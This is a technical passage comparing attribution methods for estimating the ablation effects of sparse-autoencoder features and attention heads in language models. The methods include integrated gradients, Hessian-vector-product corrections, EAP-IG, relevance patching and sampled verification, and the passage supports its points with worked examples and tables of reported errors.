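Curved paths between the same two points also satisfy completeness, but they divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives IG from several other sets of axioms. These results are limited because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that completeness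 concerns the effect of changing all the features at once, while an ablation changes only one.

### Why the integral is exact for one feature

Suppose that only feature $i$ moves, while the other features at the same place, the constant and the SAE error keep their values. Write $h(\alpha)$ for the metric when the feature activation is $f_i^{\text{base}} + \alpha(f_i - f_i^{\text{base}})$. By the chain rule,

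$$h'(\alpha) = (f_i - f_i^{\text{base}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

with the gradient taken at the intermediate activation. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

$$(f_i - f_i^{\text{base}})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 h'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = h(1) - h(0) = m(f_i) - m(f_i^{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side is how much the metric falls when the feature is set to its baseline, which is the ablation effect with its sign reversed. The proof works even if the curve is far from straight or has kinks, like the one in a ReLU, but it doesn't allow jumps.

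Every gradient in the average comes from a fresh run of the later layers, so the integral accounts for all the nonlinearities in those layers, including saturation. In the invented example of backup heads, where $m = a + 0.7(1-a)^4$, the ordinary gradient predicted a fall of 1, but the true fall was 0.3. The slope is 1 when the name mover is at full strength and −1.8 when it is off, because the backup heads compensate strongly when it is off. The average slope over the whole range is exactly 0.3, which matches the true fall.

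For a single feature, averaging gradients has no practical advantage, because an exact ablation takes one forward pass and IG takes several forward and backward passes to approximate the same number. Averaging saves computation only when the same passes are used for many features at once.

### Where to take the gradients

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the path, so it replaces the integral with an average over a few points. The choice of points matters as much as their number. In the attention example, a feature keeps a score at 6, and removing it lowers the score to 0 and reduces the attention weight by 0.498. The table shows the estimates of this reduction from different sets of points.

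| Points | Scores used | Estimated fall in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value only | 6 | 0.015 |
| Halfway point only | 3 | 0.271 |
| The two ends | 0, 6 | 0.757 |
| Three midpoints | 1, 3, 5 | 0.497 |
| Ten points, including the baseline but not the actual value | 0, 0.6, …, 5.4 | 0.572 |
| Ten points, including the actual value but not the baseline | 0.6, 1.2, …, 6 | 0.423 |

The three midpoints give a more accurate estimate than the ten points that include the baseline. For the midpoints, we divide the range into three equal stretches and take the gradient in the middle of each. Within a stretch, the curve is steeper than at the midpoint on the side nearer the baseline and flatter on the other side, so the two errors mostly cancel. The ten points are all at the steep end of their stretches, so their errors all have the same sign and the total is 15% too large.

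The size of this error is easy to predict. With $N$ points that include the baseline but not the actual value, the estimate is too large by about

$$\frac{f_i - f_i^{\text{base}}}{2N}\,\big(\text{slope at baseline} - \text{slope at actual value}\big)$$

which here is $0.3 \times (0.25 - 0.0025) = 0.074$. Including both ends and giving each of them half weight removes most of it, and brings the estimate to 0.497. This takes almost no extra computation, because ordinary gradient attribution already produces the slope at the actual value.

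A single gradient at the halfway point is far off in this example, but it is exact whenever the metric is a quadratic function of the feature. In that case, it corrects for the curvature without requiring a second derivative. In the example from Edin and colleagues, where an attention score equals $20x^2$ and $x$ goes from 3 to 0, the gradient at 1.5 is 60. Multiplying by 3 gives 180, the true decrease, whereas the estimate from the gradient at 3 was 360.

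A sharper curve requires more points for an accurate estimate. If the feature held the attention score at 30, the true fall would be 0.5, but nearly all of it would happen in the 20% of the path closest to the baseline. Three midpoints, at 5, 15 and 25, would give an estimate of only 0.07, while ten midpoints would give 0.48.

For networks that classify images and text, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The *Integrated Gradients* function in Captum, an attribution library, uses 50 steps by default, placed by Gauss–Legendre quadrature. This rule spaces and weights the points unevenly so that $n$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2n - 1$ exactly. With three points, it gives 0.501 in the attention example.

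Completeness provides a check on the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up all the scores, comparing the total with the actual difference between the two outputs, and using more steps if the two don't match. The comparison takes only two forward passes, but it can miss errors of opposite sign because they cancel in the total.

### Moving one feature or all of them

A backward pass gives the gradient for every feature of an SAE at once, so the cheap way to compute IG is to move all of them from their baselines together. In pseudocode, using midpoints:

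```
for each SAE location:
    total = 0
    for k in 0, 1, ..., N-1:
        alpha = (k + 0.5) / N
        f = f_base + alpha * (f_actual - f_base)   # all features, all positions
        run the model with this SAE's features set to f
        backward(m)
        total = total + f.grad
    score = (f_actual - f_base) * total / N        # expected fall in m
```

The number of passes no longer depends on the number of features. But the gradient for one feature now comes from a model in which all the other features at that location have also moved, and the exactness proof doesn't cover this case. The table compares the two kinds of removal for three small metrics, with baselines of zero and enough steps to make the integral exact. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for feature 1 and the second is for feature 2. $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve of an attention weight.

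| Metric | Activations | True fall, each removed alone | Ordinary gradient | IG, moved together | True fall, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 f_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| $\sigma(f_1 + f_2)$ | 5, 1 | 0.266, 0.004 | 0.012, 0.002 | 0.415, 0.083 | 0.498 |

In the product $f_1 f_2$, each feature is essential, so removing either one lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The gradient for feature 1 equals $f_2$, which rises from 0 to 1 along the joint path and averages 0.5. In the metric $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$, either feature is enough, so removing one does nothing. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the joint path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 for the second half, where the sum is above 1, so the average is again 0.5. Joint IG therefore can't distinguish a pair of features that are both essential from a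 pair in which either can replace the other, while the ordinary gradient equals the ablation effect in both cases.

The attention weight in the last row is a more typical case of saturation. For the large feature, the ordinary gradient is about 22 times too small, while joint IG is only 1.6 times too large. Joint IG is less accurate for the small feature, where it is about 20 times too large and the ordinary gradient is 1.7 times too small. Removing the small feature alone barely changes the weight, which stays saturated, but joint IG assigns that feature a sixth of the total because the feature supplies a sixth of the score.

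Using more steps or a different path can't fix this, because any method that satisfies completeness produces scores that add up to the effect of removing all the features together. The separate ablation effects add up to 2 for the product and 0 for the minimum, but removing both features lowers the metric by 1 in each case. When features interact like this, no set of scores can both satisfy completeness and equal the ablation effects.

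Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a related example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. IG gives $x_1$ the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on one by one, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Neither method predicts both ablation effects, since setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1.

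Joint IG can still be the better choice for some purposes, such as looking for a mechanism. If two features are redundant, the ordinary gradient gives both a score of zero, and a researcher would miss the mechanism. Joint IG would shortlist both, and exact ablations could then show that neither is needed on its own.

### The version used for sparse features

Marks and colleagues score SAE features and SAE errors with IG at ten points. The compute they report grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model but not with the number of features, so all the features at one location must move together. This isn't clear from their formula alone, which is for a single component and seems to describe the exact version. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also describe the procedure as going through the model one sublayer at a time, with a separate set of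 forward passes for each.

Marks and colleagues justify processing features in parallel by noting that none of them is downstream of another. This makes it possible to set all the values at once, but the joint path isn't equivalent to separate paths, because the features can still interact in later layers, as the two features in the product do.

Their ten points include the baseline and leave out the actual value, so their estimates have the kind of error that raised 0.498 to 0.572 in the attention example. The formula in their 2024 preprint also leaves out the division by the number of steps. Taken literally, it would make every score ten times too large on a straight line. The version published in 2025 includes the division, and for one feature it reads

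$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{f_i^{\text{base}} - f_i}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{N} f_i + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) f_i^{\text{base}}} \qquad N = 10$$

A constant factor would not change the ranking of the features, but it would change which features pass a fixed threshold. Marks and colleagues use such a threshold to choose the features in a circuit.

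Pythia-70M has six layers with three SAEs each, plus one SAE for the embeddings, so joint IG with ten steps at each of these 19 locations takes 190 forward and backward passes. That is about as much computation as 570 forward passes, compared with three for the ordinary gradient. The average numbers of active features that Marks and colleagues report add up to about 1,860 per token across the 19 SAEs. A six-token prompt such as "The athlete that the managers like" would therefore need about 11,000 exact zero ablations, or roughly 20 times the computation of joint IG.

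The saving over exact ablation grows with the size of the model, but so does the cost compared with a single gradient. For the 60-layer model with 180 SAEs from the earlier examples, ten-step IG would take 1,800 forward and backward passes in place of one. (Each pass can start from the edited layer instead of the beginning, which cuts this by up to half.)

In exchange, averaging gradients along the path improved the estimates where the ordinary gradient was least accurate, in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream. The estimates were compared with exact effects measured one component at a time, so moving all the components together evidently did little harm there.

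The design of the prompts probably helped. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject noun is singular or plural, and in Pythia the output of the first MLP depends only on the token at its own position. Its features can therefore change only at the subject, where about five of them are active on a typical token. With so few features changing, there is little opportunity for the interactions that make a joint path give a different result from a single-feature path. Deeper in the model, the difference between the prompts has spread to other positions, and many more features change at once.

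### A zero baseline

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used the same method with a baseline of zero to study sentences that first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The metric was the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. In Pythia-70M, 65 features had an estimated effect above the threshold of 0.1 for sentences of this type, and 155 did for another type.

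The printed formula has a small normalisation mistake: it sums eleven terms, from $k = 0$ to $k = 10$, but divides by ten. When the gradient is constant along the path, this makes each score 10% too large, enough to lift a feature with a true effect of 0.095 over the threshold. In the attention example, the printed formula gives 0.573. Dividing by eleven gives 0.521, and weighting the two end points by half gives 0.497.

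Hanna and Mueller defend zero as a baseline by arguing that an SAE feature is active only when it moves the model's activation away from its mean. This argument is reasonable for removing one feature, but it is less clear that it applies to the start of a joint path, where every SAE feature is off at every position and the model receives little more than the same constant vector at each token.

### Edge attribution with IG

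Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, uses IG to score edges between attention heads and MLPs. It blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the whole model on each blend, and averages the gradients at every edge. Because it doesn't overwrite activations inside the model, one set of passes covers all the layers, so with five steps it takes five times as long as the ordinary gradient, however deep the model is.

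EAP-IG has a disadvantage because activations inside the model don't change linearly when the inputs do. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a later activation is $z = x^2$, and the metric is $m = z^2$. Moving $z$ evenly from 0 to 1 gives an average gradient of 1, and so the correct effect of 1. Moving $x$ evenly keeps $z$ small for most of the way, so the average of the gradient $2z = 2x^2$ and the estimated effect are both only 2/3. EAP-IG therefore isn't guaranteed to be exact for an internal component, even with unlimited steps and only one component.

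Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with the ordinary gradient and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. EAP-IG's estimates correlated with the exact effects above 0.8 on every task, and always more strongly than the ordinary gradient's. But their average error was only slightly smaller, and not on every task. EAP-IG's ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact patching than the ordinary gradient's did, although EAP-IG was better at identifying the most important edges, up to about the top 50.

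This was enough to produce better circuits, as measured by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits from the ordinary gradient had zero faithfulness until they contained about 1,000 edges, because the method scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. EAP-IG ranked this edge highly. On the task of deciding which of two people received something, IG didn't help much. With the logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

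Three steps worked about as well as fifty, and averaging the gradients from the two unblended prompts did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. In the attention example, this two-point average gives 0.757 instead of the correct 0.498, which is inaccurate but closer than 0.015. Hanna and colleagues suggest that finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral, and that matched prompts may produce activations that are close together, unlike those of a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline. Moving one sublayer at a time, as Marks and colleagues do, gave similar faithfulness but took more computation.

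IG also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as the metric, because its gradient is zero on the unedited run but generally nonzero at the blended inputs. All these results are for edges between large components, and EAP-IG may rank SAE features better or worse than it ranks edges.

### The baseline and the states in between

Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output on the original prompt and the output at the baseline, so their total depends on the baseline. On Hanna and colleagues' task of naming the country for a capital city, the logit difference averaged 6.12 on the original prompts and −6.72 on prompts with another capital. If the second prompt is the baseline, a complete set of scores adds up to 12.84 on average, about twice the logit difference on the original prompts. On the task about who received something, the averages were 3.80 and 0.03,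 so the total is 3.77, close to the original logit difference.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no visible content, such as a black image. An output near zero isn't sufficient, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions relative to that picture would partly reflect the alterations. For text, they replace each word's embedding with a vector of zeros, although that vector corresponds to no real word.

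Even with a sensible baseline, the path may pass through states that the model doesn't normally encounter. In the earlier table of invented features, "plural noun" is at 3 on "The teachers" and 0 on "The teacher", while "singular noun" goes from 0 to 2. Halfway between the prompts, the plural feature is at 1.5 and the singular feature is at 1, so the model receives a subject that is both plural and singular. Intermediate activations can also take values that the SAE never produces. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 and an activation of 1.2 would be at 0.6 halfway to zero, which is below the threshold. The integral is still exact for a single feature, because the gradients along the path add up to the difference between the end points. On a joint path, how the total is divided among the features depends on the model's behavior in states that may never occur in ordinary text.

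A joint path can also pass through saturated stretches that distort the scores. Take a metric that depends on one feature's share of a total, as can happen after normalisation:

$$m = \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2 + 0.1}$$

When both activations are 1, $m$ is 0.476. On the path from a joint baseline of zero, $m$ reaches 0.455 by the halfway point, so the second half contributes only 5% of the total change. Throughout that half, the gradient is positive for feature 1 and negative for feature 2. Their contributions nearly cancel in the total but still accumulate in each feature's own score, so the second half supplies 17% of feature 1's score and 29% of feature 2's.

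| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True fall when removed alone | 0.48 | −0.43 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| IG, moved together | 1.00 | −0.52 |

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that, in image classifiers, the stretches of the path where the output hardly changed contributed disproportionately to the attributions. Relying mainly on the other stretches gave more faithful results. Researchers who work with SAE features can look for the same pattern without extra computation, because the forward passes already give the metric at every point on the path. If the metric stays flat over many points while a feature's score keeps growing, an exact ablation of that feature is worth the extra forward pass.

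## Can errors be found and corrected without ablating every feature?

The simplest way to catch errors is to rank the features by the absolute value of their attribution scores, then ablate the top candidates one at a time. Each ablation replaces an estimate with an exact value. For the 60-layer model described earlier, checking the 1,000 highest-scoring features takes 1,000 forward passes instead of about 18 million.

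Kramár and colleagues call this step verification. It takes one forward pass per feature and removes false positives, but it can't recover an important feature whose score is too low for it to be selected for ablation. For example, the attention head in GPT-2 Small that ranked 7th by measured effect ranked 27th by its estimate. A researcher who checked only the top 20 heads by estimate would miss it and couldn't tell from those results that a head was missing.

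### Looking for missed features in random groups

Kramár and colleagues propose a way to check the components that ranked too low for the shortlist. They put each of these components into a group with probability $p$, patch the whole group in one run, and record the change in the metric. They repeat this with many random groups. For each component, they then take the average change in the runs that patched it and subtract the average change in the runs that didn't. If effects add up, this difference estimates the component's own effect, and every run contributes to the estimate for every component.

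The estimates are noisy, because each run also contains the effects of everything else in the group. When effects add up, the standard error after $M$ runs is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j e_j^2}{M}}$$

where $e_j$ is the effect of component $j$ and the sum covers everything in the pool. Take an invented pool of 100,000 active features, each with an effect of 0.001. After 1,000 runs the standard error is 0.01, which is hopeless for measuring an effect of 0.001 but good enough to spot an effect of 1. If five features with effects of 1 were still in the pool, the standard error would be about 0.07. This is why it helps to set aside the high-scoring features first.

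To turn the estimates into a bound, Kramár and colleagues test, for each remaining component, the hypothesis that its effect is at least some threshold. The bound is the lowest threshold at which they can reject this hypothesis for every component. The 100,000 tests don't need the stricter standard that running many tests normally requires, because the conclusion holds only if every test rejects. In the invented example, the 99% bound would be about 0.07. If the pool contained one missed feature with an effect of 1, the bound would be slightly above 1, and the researcher would know to keep looking.

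In their own tests, the researchers set aside the top 1,024 components. In one case, the bound settled fairly early at the effect of the largest missed component. In the other, there was no large miss, and the bound kept falling with more runs. The check takes the least compute for averages over many prompts, since each run can use a different prompt.

The check's weak point is its assumption that effects add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for each component is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. Suppose two features are redundant, so that removing either does nothing but removing both lowers the metric by 1. With $p = 0.1$, each gets an estimated effect of −0.1 instead of 0. This error is arguably useful, because it exposes a redundant pair. A bigger worry for SAE features is that each run in the example removes about 10,000 of them at once, and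 the model may then not behave much like the original. Kramár and colleagues tested the check on neurons and on parts of attention heads, not on features.

### A reliability score from the curvature

Zhang and Wang try to find bad estimates without any ablations. Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the linear estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top} H \boldsymbol{\delta}|}{2\,|\mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}|}$$

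Here $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change in the activation vector, $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A score well below 1 means the curvature barely matters. A score near 1 means the curvature is as large as the estimate, so the estimate may even have the wrong sign.

Computing $H$ directly is out of the question. For an activation vector with 4,096 dimensions it has about 17 million entries. But the formula only needs the product $H\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which says how the gradient changes when the activation moves in one direction. Automatic differentiation can compute this product in a few steps:

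1. Run a backward pass to get $\mathbf{g}$, and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Take the dot product $\mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$, treating $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ as a constant. The result is a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is $H\boldsymbol{\delta}$.

Suppose the metric is the product of a query $q = 3$ and a key $k = 4$, and the edit sets both to zero, so $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (-3, -4)$. The gradient is $(k, q) = (4, 3)$, and the linear estimate of the effect is −12 − 12 = −24. The dot product in step 2 is $-3k - 4q$, and its derivatives with respect to $q$ and $k$ are −4 and −3. So $H\boldsymbol{\delta} = (-4, -3)$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}H\boldsymbol{\delta} = 12 + 12 = 24$. The reliability score is 24 / 48 = 0.5. Adding half of $\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}H\boldsymbol{\delta}$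 to the linear estimate gives −24 + 12 = −12, the exact effect.

That addition is the Hessian-vector-product (HVP) correction. In Zhang and Wang's timings, computing it for all components took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching.

The reliability score gives many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. The score can also miss a bad estimate. In the earlier example of backup heads, the curvature at full strength is zero, so the reliability score is zero too, although the linear estimate is more than three times too large.

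Zhang and Wang recommend scoring everything with a plain gradient, flagging the estimates with a high $\tilde{R}$, and applying the HVP correction only to those. In GPT-2 Small this captured 97% of the benefit with a reported 28% of the computation. The saving is hard to understand, though, because computing $\tilde{R}$ requires the same $\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}H\boldsymbol{\delta}$ as the correction, so anyone who has the reliability score for a component already has its correction. The flags make more sense as a way to choose which components should get a correction that takes more computation, such as an exact ablation.

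### Splitting a large change into steps

The HVP correction removes the curvature term but leaves the cubic remainder. Zhang and Wang reduce the remainder by splitting the change into $K$ equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at the start of each one. A step that is $K$ times shorter has a cubic error $K^3$ times smaller, and there are $K$ steps, so the total is $K^2$ times smaller:

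$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{L_3\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^3}{6K^2}$$

The constant $L_3$ bounds how quickly the curvature can change along the ablation path. In GPT-2 Small, it was far larger in layer 0 than in any later layer, with a median of 0.065 compared with 0.0001 in the last layer. This fits the earlier reports of poor linear estimates near the input.

Ablation lowers the saturated attention weight by 0.498, but a single HVP correction gives an estimate of only 0.059. The reliability score is about 3, so a researcher would at least know that something is wrong. With five steps the estimate is 0.488, and with ten it is 0.497.

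But five steps require ten backward passes, and IG reached 0.497 in this example with three. When the steps are small, each step of IG with gradients taken at midpoints has about a quarter of the multi-step correction's error and needs half as many backward passes. With the same number of backward passes, IG's error should be about 16 times smaller, so the multi-step correction has no theoretical advantage over well-placed IG points.

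### Results against integrated gradients

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "names" task, the model must choose the correct person from two, and in the "facts" task, it must complete a factual statement. The numbers in brackets are backward passes per head.

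| Model and task | Plain gradient (1) | HVP (2) | Five-step HVP (10) | IG (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
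| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

At ten backward passes per head, five-step Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction and integrated gradients (IG) tied on seven of the nine tasks where both ran, and HVP did slightly better on the other two. A single HVP step made the estimates much worse on Pythia-410M, where the changes were so large that the correction overshot.

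Zhang and Wang left IG out for the largest models because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for single-step HVP. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten-step IG takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Patching every head individually takes 1,024 forward passes, about a thirtieth of the computation, and gives the exact effects.

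IG's errors on the factual prompts are also puzzling. Zhang and Wang describe their IG as moving one head at a time, in which case it should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Yet its error on facts was 32–64% on the three smaller models, and the error of five-step HVP was within half a percentage point of IG's on each. On the Pythia-410M names task, going from 10 to 35 steps raised IG's error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Since the two approximations agree with each other but not with the measured effect, they have probably converged on some other quantity. The heads may have been moved at least partly together, but the published results are not enough to tell.

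### One component at a time, or all at once?

The definitions and error bounds in Zhang and Wang apply to one component at a time. Each component has its own change $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$, so it needs its own second backward pass. This isn't worthwhile for a single SAE feature, because an exact ablation takes about half as much computation as a backward pass.

The timings come from a batched version, which moves all the components in a single product and then reads off each one's share. That is cheap, but the share for component $i$ is

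$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^{\top}H_{ii}\boldsymbol{\delta}_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^{\top}H_{ij}\boldsymbol{\delta}_j$$

and only the first term belongs in the correction. The sum contains the component's interactions with everything else. In the earlier example with the metric $f_1 f_2$, where the plain gradient was exact, the batched correction changes both estimates from a fall of 1 to a fall of 0.5. IG gave the same wrong answer when both features moved together. For any quadratic metric, the two methods agree exactly.

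*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* describes a standard, valid way to batch the calculation. The researcher gives each component's change a random sign, computes the product, and averages over many random draws. The interaction terms are positive as often as negative, so they cancel on average. In the example, the interaction contributes +1 when the two signs match and −1 when they differ. But with only a few draws, strong interactions leave a lot of noise.

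Zhang and Wang tested the HVP correction on SAE features in the GPT-2 Small experiment described earlier. It cut the average error by 81.5% at layer 5 and 85.5% at layer 9, but the plain scores were already nearly perfect there, so it had very little to fix. A test on the Gemma models, where the plain scores were much less accurate, would be more informative. Zhang and Wang also leave the additional curvature from the SAE's encoder to future work. That curvature doesn't affect a score for the final metric, since the derivative starts after the encoder, but it would matter if the edit had to pass through another SAE's encoder.

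### Are local repairs enough?

AtP\* recomputes the softmax when a query or key is edited and treats the rest of the model as linear. Zhang and Wang argue that such local repairs are bound to be incomplete, because most of the error comes from how the whole downstream network responds. Their main evidence comes from the inputs of MLP neurons, where the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

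This comparison is weaker than it looks. If a neuron has input $z$ and output $f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = m''\,f'(z)^2 + m'\,f''(z)$$

where $m'$ and $m''$ are the derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The local contribution is $m'f''(z)$, but the correction they tested uses $f''(z)$ alone. It leaves out how much the metric depends on the neuron. Two neurons with $f'' = 0.5$ could have $m' = 2$ and $m' = -0.1$, and their local contributions would then be 1 and −0.05. A near-zero correlation is what we should expect when the factor $m'$ is missing, so it can't show how much of the curvature is local.

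They also compared the methods directly on Pythia-410M, using 20 prompts. These are typical errors, not errors on the most important components.

| | Attention heads | Neuron inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP\* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| HVP | 1.0% | 11.7% |

HVP clearly performs best here. But the experiment patched attention head outputs, which come after the head's own softmax, while AtP\*'s softmax repair is for patched queries and keys. Zhang and Wang also had to write their own version of AtP\*, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original, which blocks one layer at a time.

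When Kramár and colleagues tested the softmax repair on queries and keys, it improved the rankings. In the saturated example, it gives the exact change in the attention weight, while a single HVP step misses most of it. Local repairs are incomplete because they can't fix errors in later layers, but the softmax repair does fix a known, severe error with very little extra computation.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

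Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still uses a single backward pass but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method divides a network's output among the parts of each layer in turn, using rules meant to keep the total the same from layer to layer. The RelP score is the coefficient times the change in the activation.

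| Part of the model | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the scaling factor as a constant |
| Activation function of a neuron | Treat it as multiplication by the fixed number $f(x)/x$ |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two activations in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |
| Linear layers | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise or favours positive contributions |

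For activation functions, RelP replaces the slope of the curve with the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point. GELU, for example, is nearly flat near an input of −0.75, where its output is −0.17 and its slope is 0.0008. Setting the input to zero raises the output by 0.17, but the gradient gives an estimate of only 0.0006. RelP uses −0.17 / −0.75 = 0.227 as the coefficient, which gives the exact rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17.

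RelP's prediction is exact only if the neuron's input goes to zero. If the input goes to +0.75, the true rise is 0.75 and RelP predicts 0.34. Zeroing an SAE feature usually changes the inputs of many later neurons without taking any of them exactly to zero, so RelP is still an approximation, though it can be more accurate than the gradient.

Treating the attention weights as constants has a more serious drawback, which is that a feature gets a score of zero if it affects the output only by changing where an attention head attends. In the saturated attention example, RelP's estimate would be even worse than the gradient's. Edin and colleagues object to an earlier method with the same rule because it can discard crucial information.

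Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and the plain gradient with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task, in eight models from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. RelP correlated better with exact patching for the residual stream and MLP outputs, often by a wide margin. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with the plain gradient and 0.956 with RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. All of these components are whole vectors, for which a linear estimate does worst, so there is probably less room for improvement with individual features.

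Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried RelP on sparse features, using the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M and three types of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. The sets of features that RelP selected with a single backward pass preserved about as much of the model's performance as those from ten-step IG. This is promising for so little computation, but it doesn't show whether each feature's score matches its ablation effect, because they compared the selected sets and not the individual scores.

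*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that the choice of method matters a lot. It compared RelP with EAP-IG, the edge version of IG, on six tasks in five models. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Of the components that either method selected for a task, both selected 23% (a Jaccard index of 0.23). For individual neurons, the overlap was 16%. EAP-IG's selections for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 56%. The two methods can't both be ranking components accurately by the same effect, but without exact ablations we can't tell from their disagreement which one to believe.

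### When the goal is a joint effect

GIM also changes the rules of the backward pass, but it is designed to estimate the joint effect of changing several attention scores, so its poor estimates of single ablations are unsurprising. It did, however, reduce the error for a typical attention head in the 20-prompt comparison.

On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang found that the plain gradient's top five heads included 46% of the true top five on average, and GIM's included 24%. GIM is therefore a poor choice for a researcher who wants a list to check with single ablations. Edin and colleagues evaluated GIM on edges between components and on input tokens, but not on SAE features.

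### Learning from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that, on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Guided-AP therefore takes exact measurements of a small sample of components from across the whole range of scores, and adds the median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses the rest of its measurement budget to measure the highest-scoring components exactly.

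Suppose the errors in a sample of five components are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.40. The median is −0.02, so every unmeasured estimate moves down by 0.02. Correcting by the mean, +0.064, would raise the estimates instead, which is the wrong direction for all but the one unusual component.

The sample has to represent the components that remain unmeasured. Reusing the errors of the top-ranked components instead increased the total error in eight of nine settings, although it would require less computation because the researcher measures those components anyway.

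With 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had a 17–26% lower average error than simple verification, which spends the same amount of time measuring only the top-ranked neurons. It also beat the tested versions of HVP and IG on a smaller set of prompts. Both Guided-AP and simple verification found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP's advantage is that it estimates the many small effects more accurately. This helps when adding up effects or comparing their sizes, but hardly helps when making a shortlist of important neurons.

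A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task. For attention heads in two Qwen models, it cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75–79%, but it increased the error by 52% on the names task in one of those models. Where it helped, it would start to save computation only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

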